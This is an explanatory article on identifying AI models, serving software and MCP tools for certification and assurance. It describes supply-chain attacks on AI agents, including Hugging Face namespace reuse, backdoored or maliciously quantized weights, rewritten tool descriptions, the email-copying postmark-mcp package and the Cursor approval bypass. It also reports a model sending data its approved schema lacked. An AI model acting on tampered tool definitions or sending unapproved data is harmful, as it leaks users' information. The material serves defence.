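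None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. A vendor that advertises an AI Act certificate today is not yet required to hold one, so the relying party should check who issued it and under which procedure.

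### A hash or a web address

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which other companies build into their own products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on August 2, 2025, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, and models released before the rules took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers may show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it fill in a standard form for each model, update it when something material changes and keep it for at least ten years.

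The *Model Documentation Form* has a "Model authenticity" entry for evidence of the model's origin and authenticity. The form suggests a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or a URL endpoint (the web address where customers' software sends requests) if the provider offers the model as a service.

A hash is much stronger evidence than an address that a model is unchanged, because anyone who has the files can check them against the hash. An address shows where to reach the service, and a secure connection can also confirm that the right company operates it. But the company can replace the model without changing the address, as with the label "assistant-latest" in the earlier example.

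A hash alone does not show who made the files, but a provider that enters one in the form attests to that value. If it enters an address instead, it attests only to a location.

The form marks this entry for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can see it only on request, and not for companies that build on the model. The provider needs to fill it in only "where available". Downstream companies do receive the model's name and the names of any earlier models it derives from. They can also ask for the hash, since the code encourages providers to publish the information. The code exempts free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, but that matters less here because anyone can download those models and compute the hash.

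### One version or a whole developer

Some assessments name an exact version. FIOR, a British company, sells the AI Gateway, software that identifies AI agents and blocks actions they aren't permitted to take. In November 2026 it announced that the security firm NCC Group had examined 72 security claims about the product, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that NCC found no unmet claims and had one doubt, about accessibility for people with disabilities. The findings apply only to version 26.2, and later releases need reassessment.

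A version number identifies what was examined far better than "the AI Gateway" would, but FIOR assigns that number itself. NCC's report is dated November 9 and FIOR released version 26.2 on November 12, so a buyer needs to know that the released files are the ones NCC examined. A hash of the examined files would let the buyer check. The gateway also draws on threat intelligence and connects to a control service that FIOR hosts. FIOR could presumably change either without giving the customer's copy a new version number.

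According to Biometric Update, this kind of assessment tests whether a product can protect itself, not whether every advertised security function works. It therefore doesn't prove to a bank that the gateway stops misbehaving agents. The assessment is also not a certification, although the product may carry the label "Cyber Resilience Assessed".

Audits under an Illinois law, SB 315, have a much broader scope because they cover the developer itself. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits begin in 2028. A good result would support trust in how the company behaves, but a buyer would need separate evidence about any particular model. A system could also change several times between annual audits.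 Anthropic, for example, changed the safeguards around Claude Fable 5 within about three weeks of releasing it.

The table compares the schemes, along with the documentation form, which is a provider's own record and involves no outside test.

| Scheme | Object identified | Retest interval | Duty to report changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Annual audit in Copilot's case | To the certifier, for major changes to the management system or scope |
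| AIUC-1 | The agents named in the scope | At least every 3 months for listed risks | None in the requirements; the vendor approves changes in-house |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | AI system, by unspecified identification data | No fixed interval; reassessment to extend after at most 4 or 5 years | To the notified body, for changes that could affect compliance or purpose |
| Model Documentation Form | Model, by hash or web address | None | Provider updates the form after material changes |
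| NCC Group's review of FIOR | AI Gateway version 26.2 | Each later release needs reassessment | Findings do not carry over to later releases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Every year from 2028 | Relying party should ask the developer |

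## Identifying the model, its origin and its serving software

An assessor can pin a model directly if its files are available, either because anyone may download them or because the deployer runs its own copy. The model is then a folder of files. The weights fill nearly all of it, but the smaller files also affect the output, so the assessor has to hash every one:

- the weight files, often dozens of them for a large model
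- the configuration file, which describes the model's structure
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the tokens that the model reads
- the chat template, a short script that arranges the system prompt, the conversation and the tool definitions in the format the model learned in training
- any adapters, which are small files of extra weights that modify the main ones
- any loading scripts, which run when the host starts the model.

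The chat template is easy to overlook. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, published by the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, advises users of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to use a copy whose chat template dates from after a certain update. Copies from before and after that update could have identical weights but differ in how reliably they call tools.

Loading scripts matter because someone who edits them can change what the model does, or attack the machine, without changing any weights. For example, the launch command in SGLang's guide *Kimi K2.6* includes the option `--trust-remote-code`, which lets SGLang run code that comes with the model.

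### Signing the folder

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing such a folder, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that comes down to three steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
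2. The publisher signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
3. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.

The signature covers the manifest and every file it lists, so a user can verify the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. It does not cover anything outside the folder, such as the serving stack, the system prompt or the tools. IBM, which offers this check for its own models, tells users to first make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file. Added files matter because an extra script might run at start-up even if every listed file is intact.

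The user also has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker can alter a model and sign it with their own key, and that signature will be mathematically valid. OMS accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates, bare keys and Sigstore, an open-source system that can tie a signature to an account such as an email address. IBM's instructions give the address its users should look for. With a bare key, the user needs some other trustworthy way to learn who owns it.

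Support for signing is still uneven. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue, while IBM calls its signing feature experimental.

A release with a valid signature can still be unsafe. In October 2026, according to TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to pass requests to AI models. A company would have noticed the change if it had pinned an earlier, reviewed version, but if it had pinned the malicious one, the check would have passed.

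The standard tools also hash files rather than the weights inside them. The documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library mentions tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights, as a possible unit for hashing, but the library supports only files and parts of files. If a host saves the same weights in another file format, the hashes change even though the weights haven't. The order of fields in JSON causes the same problem, which a canonical form solves, but there is no canonical form for weights.

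An assessor should hash the files it loads for the test, not just copy the hashes from the developer's manifest. If the developer's signature also verifies against those files, readers know that the tested copy is the published one.

### Why a repository name is a poor identifier

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, identifies each model by an account name and a model name, as in `AcmeAI/refund-model`. A certificate might identify the model by this full name. But *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that when a developer deleted an account, anyone could register its name and publish a different model under the same full name. Software that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement.

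The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google and Microsoft and in thousands of open-source projects. They registered some of the names and confirmed that both catalogues delivered their substitute.

A company takeover can make the problem harder to notice. If a developer moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so people who use the old name see no interruption. If the developer then deletes the old account and a stranger registers it, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model, still without interruption. Google now scans daily for models under abandoned names and blocks them, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

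They advise developers to pin a particular commit, which is a saved state of the repository, and to keep sensitive models in storage they control. A commit's identifier is much better than a name because Git, the software that manages these repositories, computes it from the content. If the original repository disappears, a request for that commit should fail instead of returning a stranger's files. But Git usually computes these identifiers with the broken SHA-1 algorithm, so a certificate should also list SHA-256 hashes of the files.

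### What a provenance record adds

A hash identifies a set of weights without revealing where they came from. Suppose researchers discover that a popular base model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. A hospital runs a fine-tuned model that it bought from a startup. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the hospital can't use it to tell whether its model was built on the backdoored one. If the startup's provenance record includes the base model's hash, the hospital can quickly find out.

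Several formats exist for such records, and they overlap. A statement in the in-toto format has a subject, which is the hash of a model or file, and a predicate, which is a claim about it. In a proposal to the model-signing project, the developer ralphbean lists three kinds of record that fit this format:

- an OMS signature, which shows who published the model and that nobody has changed it since
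- a SLSA provenance statement (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which describes how somebody built the model
- a bill of materials, which lists the model's components, training datasets and base models.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes dividing the information between two records. The training record would cover the datasets, code, software, settings and hardware. The release record would use CycloneDX, a bill-of-materials format with a version for machine learning. It would give the model's hash, its file format, any code inside it, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs. Each claim would refer to the model's hash, so a supplier couldn't take a good record from one model and attach it to another. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal.

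C2PA, a standard better known for recording the origin of photographs, takes a similar approach. Its signed manifests can list a file's inputs as "ingredients", such as the compressed archive that a dataset came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes an attack that hides a harmful payload in unimportant layers of a model. The attack barely affects accuracy, so ordinary tests could miss it, but it would invalidate an earlier signature.

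These records are most useful as a chain. In the hospital's case, the base model's developer would sign a statement containing the hash of the original weights. The startup would sign one listing that hash as input and the fine-tuned model's hash as output, and a company that compressed the result would do the same for its own step. If one step's output doesn't match the next step's input, the reader knows where the chain breaks.

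Signing these claims doesn't make them true, and how much an outsider can check depends on the entry:

| Entry | What an outsider can check | What rests on somebody's word |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The signature, against a known identity | That the publisher kept its key safe |
| Base model | The hash of the base files; whether the two sets of weights are close, if both are public | That no other model contributed |
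| Training data | The hash of a published dataset | That the developer trained on this dataset and nothing else |
| Fine-tuning | The hash of published code and settings | That this code produced these weights |
| Conversion | The output hash, by repeating the conversion | The whole step, if repeating it gives different files |
| Scans and test results | The results, by running the scans and tests again | Results of tests that the developer keeps private |

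Training data is the weakest entry because a developer could publish the hash of a carefully cleaned dataset and train on another one. An outsider could check this only by repeating the training, which would cost about as much as the original run and would rarely produce identical weights, because small differences in hardware and timing affect the arithmetic. A record is more convincing if the company that ran the training computers also signs it, because the developer then couldn't falsify it alone.

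ralphbean asks whether the model's signature should also cover the hashes of these other records. If it doesn't, a publisher can add a record later without signing the model again, but a distributor can also remove an unfavourable one without anybody noticing. An assessor can get around this by listing in the certificate the hash of each record it relied on.

### Quantized and adapted copies

Hosts often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory and computing time. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8 bits. The rounding is coarse enough that a weight of 0.743 becomes 0.75 in a common 8-bit format.

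The quantized files have new hashes, and nothing in those hashes connects the files to the original. The evidence suggests that quantization can also lower a model's scores, even if the host regards it as "the same model". *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted copies of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and classed 13 as 16-bit and six as 8-bit. On average, the 8-bit copies scored 5.5 percentage points lower on one set of maths problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a harder set from a mathematics competition. Quick general-knowledge tests showed no gap.

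These figures need some caution because the 8-bit copies mostly ran at different companies from the 16-bit ones, so other differences in software or hardware may explain part of the gap. The paper also gives two figures for the difference between the best and worst copies on AIME, 12.5 points in the introduction and 9.5 in the results. But a loss of even half that size could matter to someone who relies on a test of the 16-bit version, and the general-knowledge result shows that a brief check may not reveal it.

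Security is another reason for separate tests. Sharif's draft standard for signing models and their outputs cites 2025 research in which attackers planted harmful weights in quantized models. The attacks succeeded 88.7% of the time, and the models still passed the standard security checks.

If converting a model always gives the same result, whoever converts it can publish the tool, its version and settings, and the model's hashes before and after. Anyone with the original can then repeat the conversion to confirm where the copy came from, but the copy still needs its own tests.

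An adapter changes a model's behaviour without changing the hash of the base weights. A host can keep one copy of a base model in memory and attach different adapters for different customers, and a check of the base weights would succeed for all of them. The certificate must therefore also list the adapter's hash or state that there is no adapter. If the deployer merges the adapter into the base weights, the resulting files need their own hash.

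### How identical weights came to behave differently

Matching every model file does not check the serving stack. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of serving failures. One, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), attributes worse answers from Claude models in August and September 2025 only to infrastructure faults.

The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

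Another fault was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so the answer to a question in English could have a Thai word in the middle.

The last of the three came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. To choose each token, the servers first picked out the most probable candidates, and the compiler bug sometimes made this step return completely wrong ones. The bug surfaced in August, when Anthropic removed a workaround from December 2024 that had hidden it. It depended partly on batch size, the number of requests a server processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

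The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared in April 2026 after the complaints mentioned earlier. The trouble came from three changes to the product, while the model and the servers were fine. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. A bug then made Claude lose its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. Finally, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

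| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | From September 4 | 30 |
| Unlikely tokens on TPU servers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler bug | August 25, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | 10 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Lost reasoning after idle sessions | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
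| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

Detection took up much of this time. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not start investigating until late August. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public notice about the incident, did not list Opus 3 as affected until September 12. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. In 2026, too, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the faults at first.

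A customer's own tests would probably have done no better. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, a batch of 100 independent test requests had about a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). The customer would then have had to notice that one answer was slightly worse. The requests also weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

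OpenAI has also found faults like these. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the company's search for the cause of complaints about Codex, its programming agent. The team found no single large fault, but it did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse. It also found a bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions and made some answers switch language mid-sentence.

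### The same Kimi weights at different hosts

Those cases all involve companies that run their own models. With open weights, many hosts serve the same model, each with its own serving stack. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI compared hosts of its Kimi models by sending 4,000 requests to each and measuring two things.

One was whether a host's copy called a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own service. Precision is the share of the copy's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of the Moonshot service's calls that the copy also made. The score combines them:

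F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Output varies from run to run, so even Moonshot's own service did not produce perfectly matching results. On the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, agreement across its repeated runs averaged 84%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. The other measure was the share of tool calls in the correct format.

In the results of November 15, 2025, two of the 12 outside hosts failed the first measure for this version. Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%, and the Nebius copy made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot's service. The outside hosts' format scores ranged from 71.96% to 100%. Groq's copy formatted every call correctly despite failing the first measure.

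The results suggest that many of the low scores came from the hosts' serving software rather than from cost-cutting. Moonshot also tested vLLM and SGLang, the open-source programs that many hosts build on, and they scored 76% and 73.13% on format. Four hosts scored between 71.96% and 72.86%, so they may have been running similar software without extra corrections. Moonshot's advice to hosts supports this explanation, since it recommends newer software versions, a fix for the labels on earlier tool calls, and a method that forces output into the required format.

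Moonshot's own service corrects those labels before the conversation reaches the model. Its results therefore depend on software that is not in the folder of weights, and a host could load every file correctly and still do worse. Moonshot also competes with these hosts, although it has published the testing tool and half of the test requests so that others can check the results.

A later account, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traces a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot now enforces the correct settings on its own service. It also found widespread differences between outside hosts and its own service. Its newer set of checks includes AIME 2025 because long answers expose memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so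 a host could run it after every major software update, though perhaps not after every small one.

### What to record about the serving stack

Each of these faults points to something that a certificate should identify:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Serving program and version | Outdated versions handled Kimi's tool calls badly |
| Compiler version and number formats | A compiler bug removed likely tokens from Claude's choices |
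| Hardware type | Codex did slightly worse on some older machines |
| Launch options | They determine how the program reads tool calls and whether it runs code from the model's folder |
| Sampling and reasoning settings, as explicit values | Wrong settings lowered Kimi's scores; a new default weakened Claude Code |
| Changes the host makes to inputs and outputs | Moonshot corrects the labels on tool calls before the model reads them |
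| Routing rules | Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for longer inputs |

Much of the serving setup exists as files the host can hash. Many hosts pack the serving program and the software it needs into a container image, a single package that already has a hash. The launch options and routing rules can go into a configuration file. The hardware type has no hash, so the host has to state it.

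Approvals need to state the actual values of settings because the meaning of "default" can change. Claude Code's default reasoning effort changed on March 4, 2026. An approval of the product "with default reasoning" would have seemed to cover it both before and after the change, but an approval that specified high reasoning effort would not have covered the new default.

Some variation will remain whatever the host records. Nobody can fix which batch a request lands in, because that depends on what other customers are doing at that moment. Hashes of the serving stack will also flag many harmless changes. The Codex team found that newer software had added two blank lines around the tool descriptions sent to the model, and concluded that this did not affect performance. Still, a dated list of changes to the serving stack would have given Anthropic's customers possible causes to check in August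 2025, when the company itself did not immediately connect the complaints with its traffic change.

### Models that the customer cannot hash

Customers of a hosted model don't have its files, so they depend on whatever identifier the provider offers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of identity in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* A family name, such as Qwen, covers many related models. A variant name refers to a particular release, such as a dated or "thinking" version. Only a checkpoint is one exact set of weights, and a claim about a checkpoint requires evidence about the weights themselves. They also treat the same model at two providers as two different services that each change over time. A certificate for a hosted model therefore has to name the provider as well as the model.

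A plain endpoint name such as `acme-large` is the weakest identifier because it can stay the same when the model changes, as can the label "assistant-latest" and the web address in the EU's documentation form. If an endpoint name is the only identifier available, the certificate should cover only the dates of the test.

Providers usually promise not to change the weights behind a dated snapshot name such as `acme-large-2026-03-01`. Customers seem to want this stability. In traffic from late 2025, Li and colleagues found that older models were still in use after newer ones were released. They suggest that companies stay with a version that has passed their own tests, although the data can't confirm this.

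The promise may cover only the weights. None of the six problems in the table of Anthropic's faults required new weights, so a snapshot name could have stayed the same through all of them. A provider can also change the filters around a snapshot, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Providers eventually retire snapshots, and the approval then covers a model that is no longer available.

A statement signed by the provider can include much more, such as the endpoint, the hash of the weight manifest, the number format, the version of the serving software and the period for which these details hold. The customer still has to take the provider's word for the hashes. But if the hash in June's statement differs from the one in March's, the customer knows that something changed.

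Sharif's draft would go further by having the provider tie a signing key to each running copy of a model and sign every answer, together with details of the model that produced it. Customers could have seen from the signatures which Sonnet 4 answers came from the servers for longer inputs, if those servers had their own keys. The draft is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, so providers do not have to follow it. A signed answer would also not prove that the stated weights produced it. Proving that requires either remote attestation or tests that recognise a model from its outputs.

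Until providers offer something of this kind, the assessor can at least note on the certificate, next to each hash, whether the assessor computed it from the files or the provider reported it.

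## Fixing the tools an agent may call

Changing an agent's tools can change what the agent does, even if the model and serving stack stay the same. A certificate therefore has to identify each tool by its definition, the block of JSON that a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server supplies for it. The current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, allows a definition to contain a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, as well as the name, description and input schema. Annotations are hints such as "this tool only reads data".

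The model reads a tool's description as instructions. Suppose the refund agent from the earlier examples has a tool called `issue_refund` whose description ends with "Ask a supervisor before refunding more than 100 euros". If the supplier deletes that sentence, the agent may stop asking, even though its system prompt is the same. The tool's schema sets what the agent can send. If the supplier adds an optional `notes` parameter, the agent could put customers' personal details there.

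A tool's description can affect an agent that never calls the tool, because the client software usually shows the model every description in advance. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks that work this way. The certificate should therefore list every tool the model can see, including those it didn't call during the test.

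A limit in a tool's schema is reliable only if the server enforces it when a call arrives. If the schema caps refunds at 100 euros, an assessor who certifies that cap should check that the server refuses a larger amount.

### How MCP handles a changed tool list

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can notify a client when its list of tools changes, but the notice doesn't describe the change. The client requests the list again and receives the new definitions, as an example in the protocol's TypeScript documentation shows.

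The specification's page on tools does not require the client to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications make clear which tools the model can see. A client can follow both recommendations and still pass a rewritten description straight to the model. According to the threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026), clients did not alert users when a definition changed.

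The proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. It was still open on May 1, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July specification has no hash field in its tool definitions. For now, anyone who wants a hash has to compute it themselves, which is safer anyway because a dishonest server could publish a false one.

An assessor also has to record the right list of tools. A server may return different tools depending on the caller's credentials, so an assessor with a limited test account might get five tools when the live agent gets nine. The certificate should state which permissions the test account had. Some servers reveal tools in stages. A participant in *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user signs in. If the assessor hashes each tool separately, the client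 can accept any subset of the certified tools and block uncertified ones.

Long tool lists arrive in pages, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) warns that if the list changes between page fetches, the result can contain duplicates or gaps. A careful assessor would fetch the whole list twice and hash it only if both copies match.

### Two approvals that outlasted the thing approved

A Cursor project can include a file that lists its MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry once and then trusted its name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that if somebody later changed the command but kept the name, Cursor ran the new command without asking. Anyone who could edit a team's shared files could therefore run software on a colleague's computer. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability*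 (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

The three researchers, from the security company Check Point, told Cursor about the flaw on July 16, 2025. Cursor released a fix on July 29 in version 1.3, which asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. The researchers published their findings on August 5. They describe their own demonstration but no attacks on real users.

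The fix ties approval to the entry's content, as a hash would. But the entry contains only a command, and the program it starts can change while the entry stays the same, for example if the command runs a package without naming a version.

The email tool postmark-mcp shows how much harm a changed package can do. It let agents send messages through the email service Postmark, and developers installed it from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The security company Koi reports that the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address linked to the package's developer. This developer had no connection with Postmark and had copied the code of Postmark's real project of the same name.

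ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the harmful version to September 17, 2025. Koi published its report on September 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, so downloads can't have stayed at Koi's weekly rate for long. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

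There was no repaired version to install. The developer deleted the package from npm, but the copies already on users' machines kept copying emails. Koi told users to uninstall the package, replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email, and search their logs.

Koi found no other change in version 1.0.16, so the tool definitions were probably identical and their hashes would still have matched. A hash of the package itself would have changed. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code.

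### Which parts of a definition to hash

A definition hash is still worth having, but its value depends on which parts of the definition it covers. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a small solo learning project, the programmer jkelly-dev1 compared 20 hashing policies using five tools and eleven invented changes. A good policy should catch the eight harmful changes and let the three harmless ones pass without an alarm.

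The policies combine four choices of what to hash with five ways of normalizing it first. Safe normalization sorts the fields, standardizes the spacing between them and replaces internal references with the content they refer to. Text folding also alters the text inside the fields by replacing some special characters with ordinary ones, deleting certain invisible characters and merging repeated spaces. The table gives the results for 12 of the 20 policies.

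| What goes into the hash | No normalization | Safe normalization | Safe normalization and text folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 caught, 0 false alarms | 0 of 8, 0 false alarms | 0 of 8, 0 false alarms |
| Name and description | 2 of 8, 2 false alarms | 2 of 8, 1 false alarm | 1 of 8, 0 false alarms |
| Every field that MCP defines | 6 of 8, 3 false alarms | 6 of 8, 1 false alarm | 5 of 8, 0 false alarms |
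| The whole definition as it arrived | 7 of 8, 3 false alarms | 7 of 8, 1 false alarm | 6 of 8, 0 false alarms |

In jkelly-dev1's setup, a person sees the tool's name and description on the approval screen. Hashing only those two fields after text folding caught one of eight harmful changes. It also raised no false alarms, so an operator would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Most of the changes it missed were in fields the reviewer never sees. One such change adds a marker that copies a parameter's value into the header of a web request, where network equipment can read it. The specification tells developers not to mark passwords and other sensitive parameters this way, but nothing warns the person who approves the tool.

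Safe normalization removed false alarms without missing any additional harmful changes. Text folding removed one more false alarm, about altered spacing, but it also missed one more harmful change because it deleted invisible characters before hashing. Those characters made the description appear on screen in a different order from the one the model reads. This supports leaving the text inside the fields unchanged, as with the spaces and line breaks in a system prompt.

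An assessor can use a published canonical form for JSON, RFC 8785, which sorts fields and removes the spacing between them without altering the text inside. An IETF working draft on securing MCP uses it for signatures. RFC 8785 doesn't replace internal references, so on jkelly-dev1's changes it would probably have caught seven of the eight and raised two false alarms.

Hashing the whole definition caught one change that hashing only MCP's own fields missed, the addition of a field that the standard doesn't define. The official Python software discards such fields as it reads the definition, so the assessor's program has to hash the JSON exactly as the server sent it.

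All 20 policies missed the remaining harmful change. The tool's schema referred to a document on another website, and somebody edited that document. The tool's definition stayed the same, so its hash did too. An assessor can refuse to certify a tool with such a reference, or fetch the document and pin it too.

The share of changes caught is weak evidence about real attacks, because jkelly-dev1 chose the changes and a different set would give different figures. A separate test of 120 calls also suggests that many of the hidden changes have little effect on a model. Five of them were tried on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, six times each, with unchanged definitions for comparison, and most made no measurable difference.

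The exception was a change that loosened a schema and added a parameter with an outside web address as its default value. Claude refused to use the tool in all six trials, while the GPT model used it every time. The GPT model never filled in the address, but it sent a ticket number that the approved schema had no field for. So a deployer can't rely on the model to detect a bad definition, and an approval based on one model's refusals may not hold after the deployer switches to another.

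### Tying the hash to a server

A tool's definition is public text that anyone can copy. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server gave the same name as an approved one and offered an identical tool. The client accepted this tool when it stored approvals under the server's name, but treated it as unapproved when it stored them under the command that started the server.

The certificate therefore needs an identifier from the deployer's own configuration, such as the launch command of a local server or the web address of a remote one, rather than the name a server reports for itself.

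A name in a public registry also does little to fix which server an agent calls. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 370 had moved their remote service to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan assumes that most of these were ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that a change of host require new consent, and that clients pin the host in the meantime.

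### Choosing how often to check

A hash reveals a change only when the client fetches the definition and checks it against the hash. MCP servers attach a `ttlMs` value to their tool lists, which is the suggested number of milliseconds the client can keep using its copy, but the server may change its tools before that time is up. A change notice from the server invalidates the copy immediately, but a dishonest server can withhold the notice.

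If a client follows a server's suggestion for how long to wait before fetching the tool list again, the server decides how often it gets checked. jkelly-dev1 simulated 12 calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that changed a tool after approval and suggested a five-minute wait. A client that followed the suggestion made nine calls after the change before noticing it. A client that limited the wait to one minute made one such call, and a client that fetched the list before every call made none. Checking more often increased traffic, with the three clients requesting the list 2, 6 and 12 times respectively.

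The official software caps the wait at 24 hours. At one call every 30 seconds, that is 2,880 calls.

These figures somewhat overstate the danger from a rewritten description, because the model still receives the approved text until the client replaces its old copy. Until then, the risk is that the server's code has changed along with the definition.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, a client can choose whether to follow the caching time a server suggests. The certificate can therefore set a maximum time between checks for each tool, such as an hour for a weather lookup, and require a new check before every payment.

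### The code behind the definition

Checking the definition before every call would not have exposed postmark-mcp. If the server runs on the deployer's own machines, the assessor can also hash its package or container image.

Fixing a server's version number does not guarantee that its tools will keep behaving the same way. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, with every server fixed at one version. Seven tools began to give different responses, three of them after a reinstall of the same versions. One possible cause is that a reinstall can bring in newer versions of packages the server depends on. The assessor should therefore pin those packages too, which developers usually do with a lock file that lists each package's exact version and hash.

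When a tool runs on a remote server, the deployer can't hash its code because the supplier holds it. Chen and colleagues propose testing the tool's behaviour instead. Before approval, the deployer sends the tool a large set of test calls and records the answers, leaving out details that always vary, such as timestamps. Later, the deployer sends a secret random selection of the same calls and compares the new answers with the old ones.

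This worked well when the test calls could expose the difference. Chen and colleagues replaced eight tools with altered versions. A check of 32 random calls wrongly accepted the replacement 0.6% of the time, and checks of 64 or more calls never did. But the replacements for two other tools always passed because they answered every available test call correctly, and they still corrupted the agent's real work. In a trial with a working agent, the checks reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9.

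Test calls also can't reveal data theft that doesn't change a tool's responses. An email tool that secretly copies each message, as postmark-mcp did, can still return the usual confirmation, so it would probably have passed. And some tools are awkward to test. A test call to a payment tool, for example, may move real money.

The certificate should state next to each tool whether the hash covers the code or only the definition, so that a relying party knows which kind of protection it has. For a remote tool that handles sensitive data, the deployer may also want a signed statement from the supplier of which version it is running, and limits on the data the agent can send.

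### First-use pinning and signed definitions

Two designs put definition hashes into practice. In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a test version of *mcp-context-protector*, a program that sits between an agent and a server. It blocks a new server until the user has read and approved the server's general instructions and the descriptions of its tools and parameters. The program stores the approved text. If a tool's description or parameters later change, the program blocks that tool and keeps the new text from the model. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

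Security engineers call this trust on first use. It works with any MCP server and requires nothing from the supplier. But the program can't verify who published a tool, and a harmful tool that the user approves at first use stays approved.

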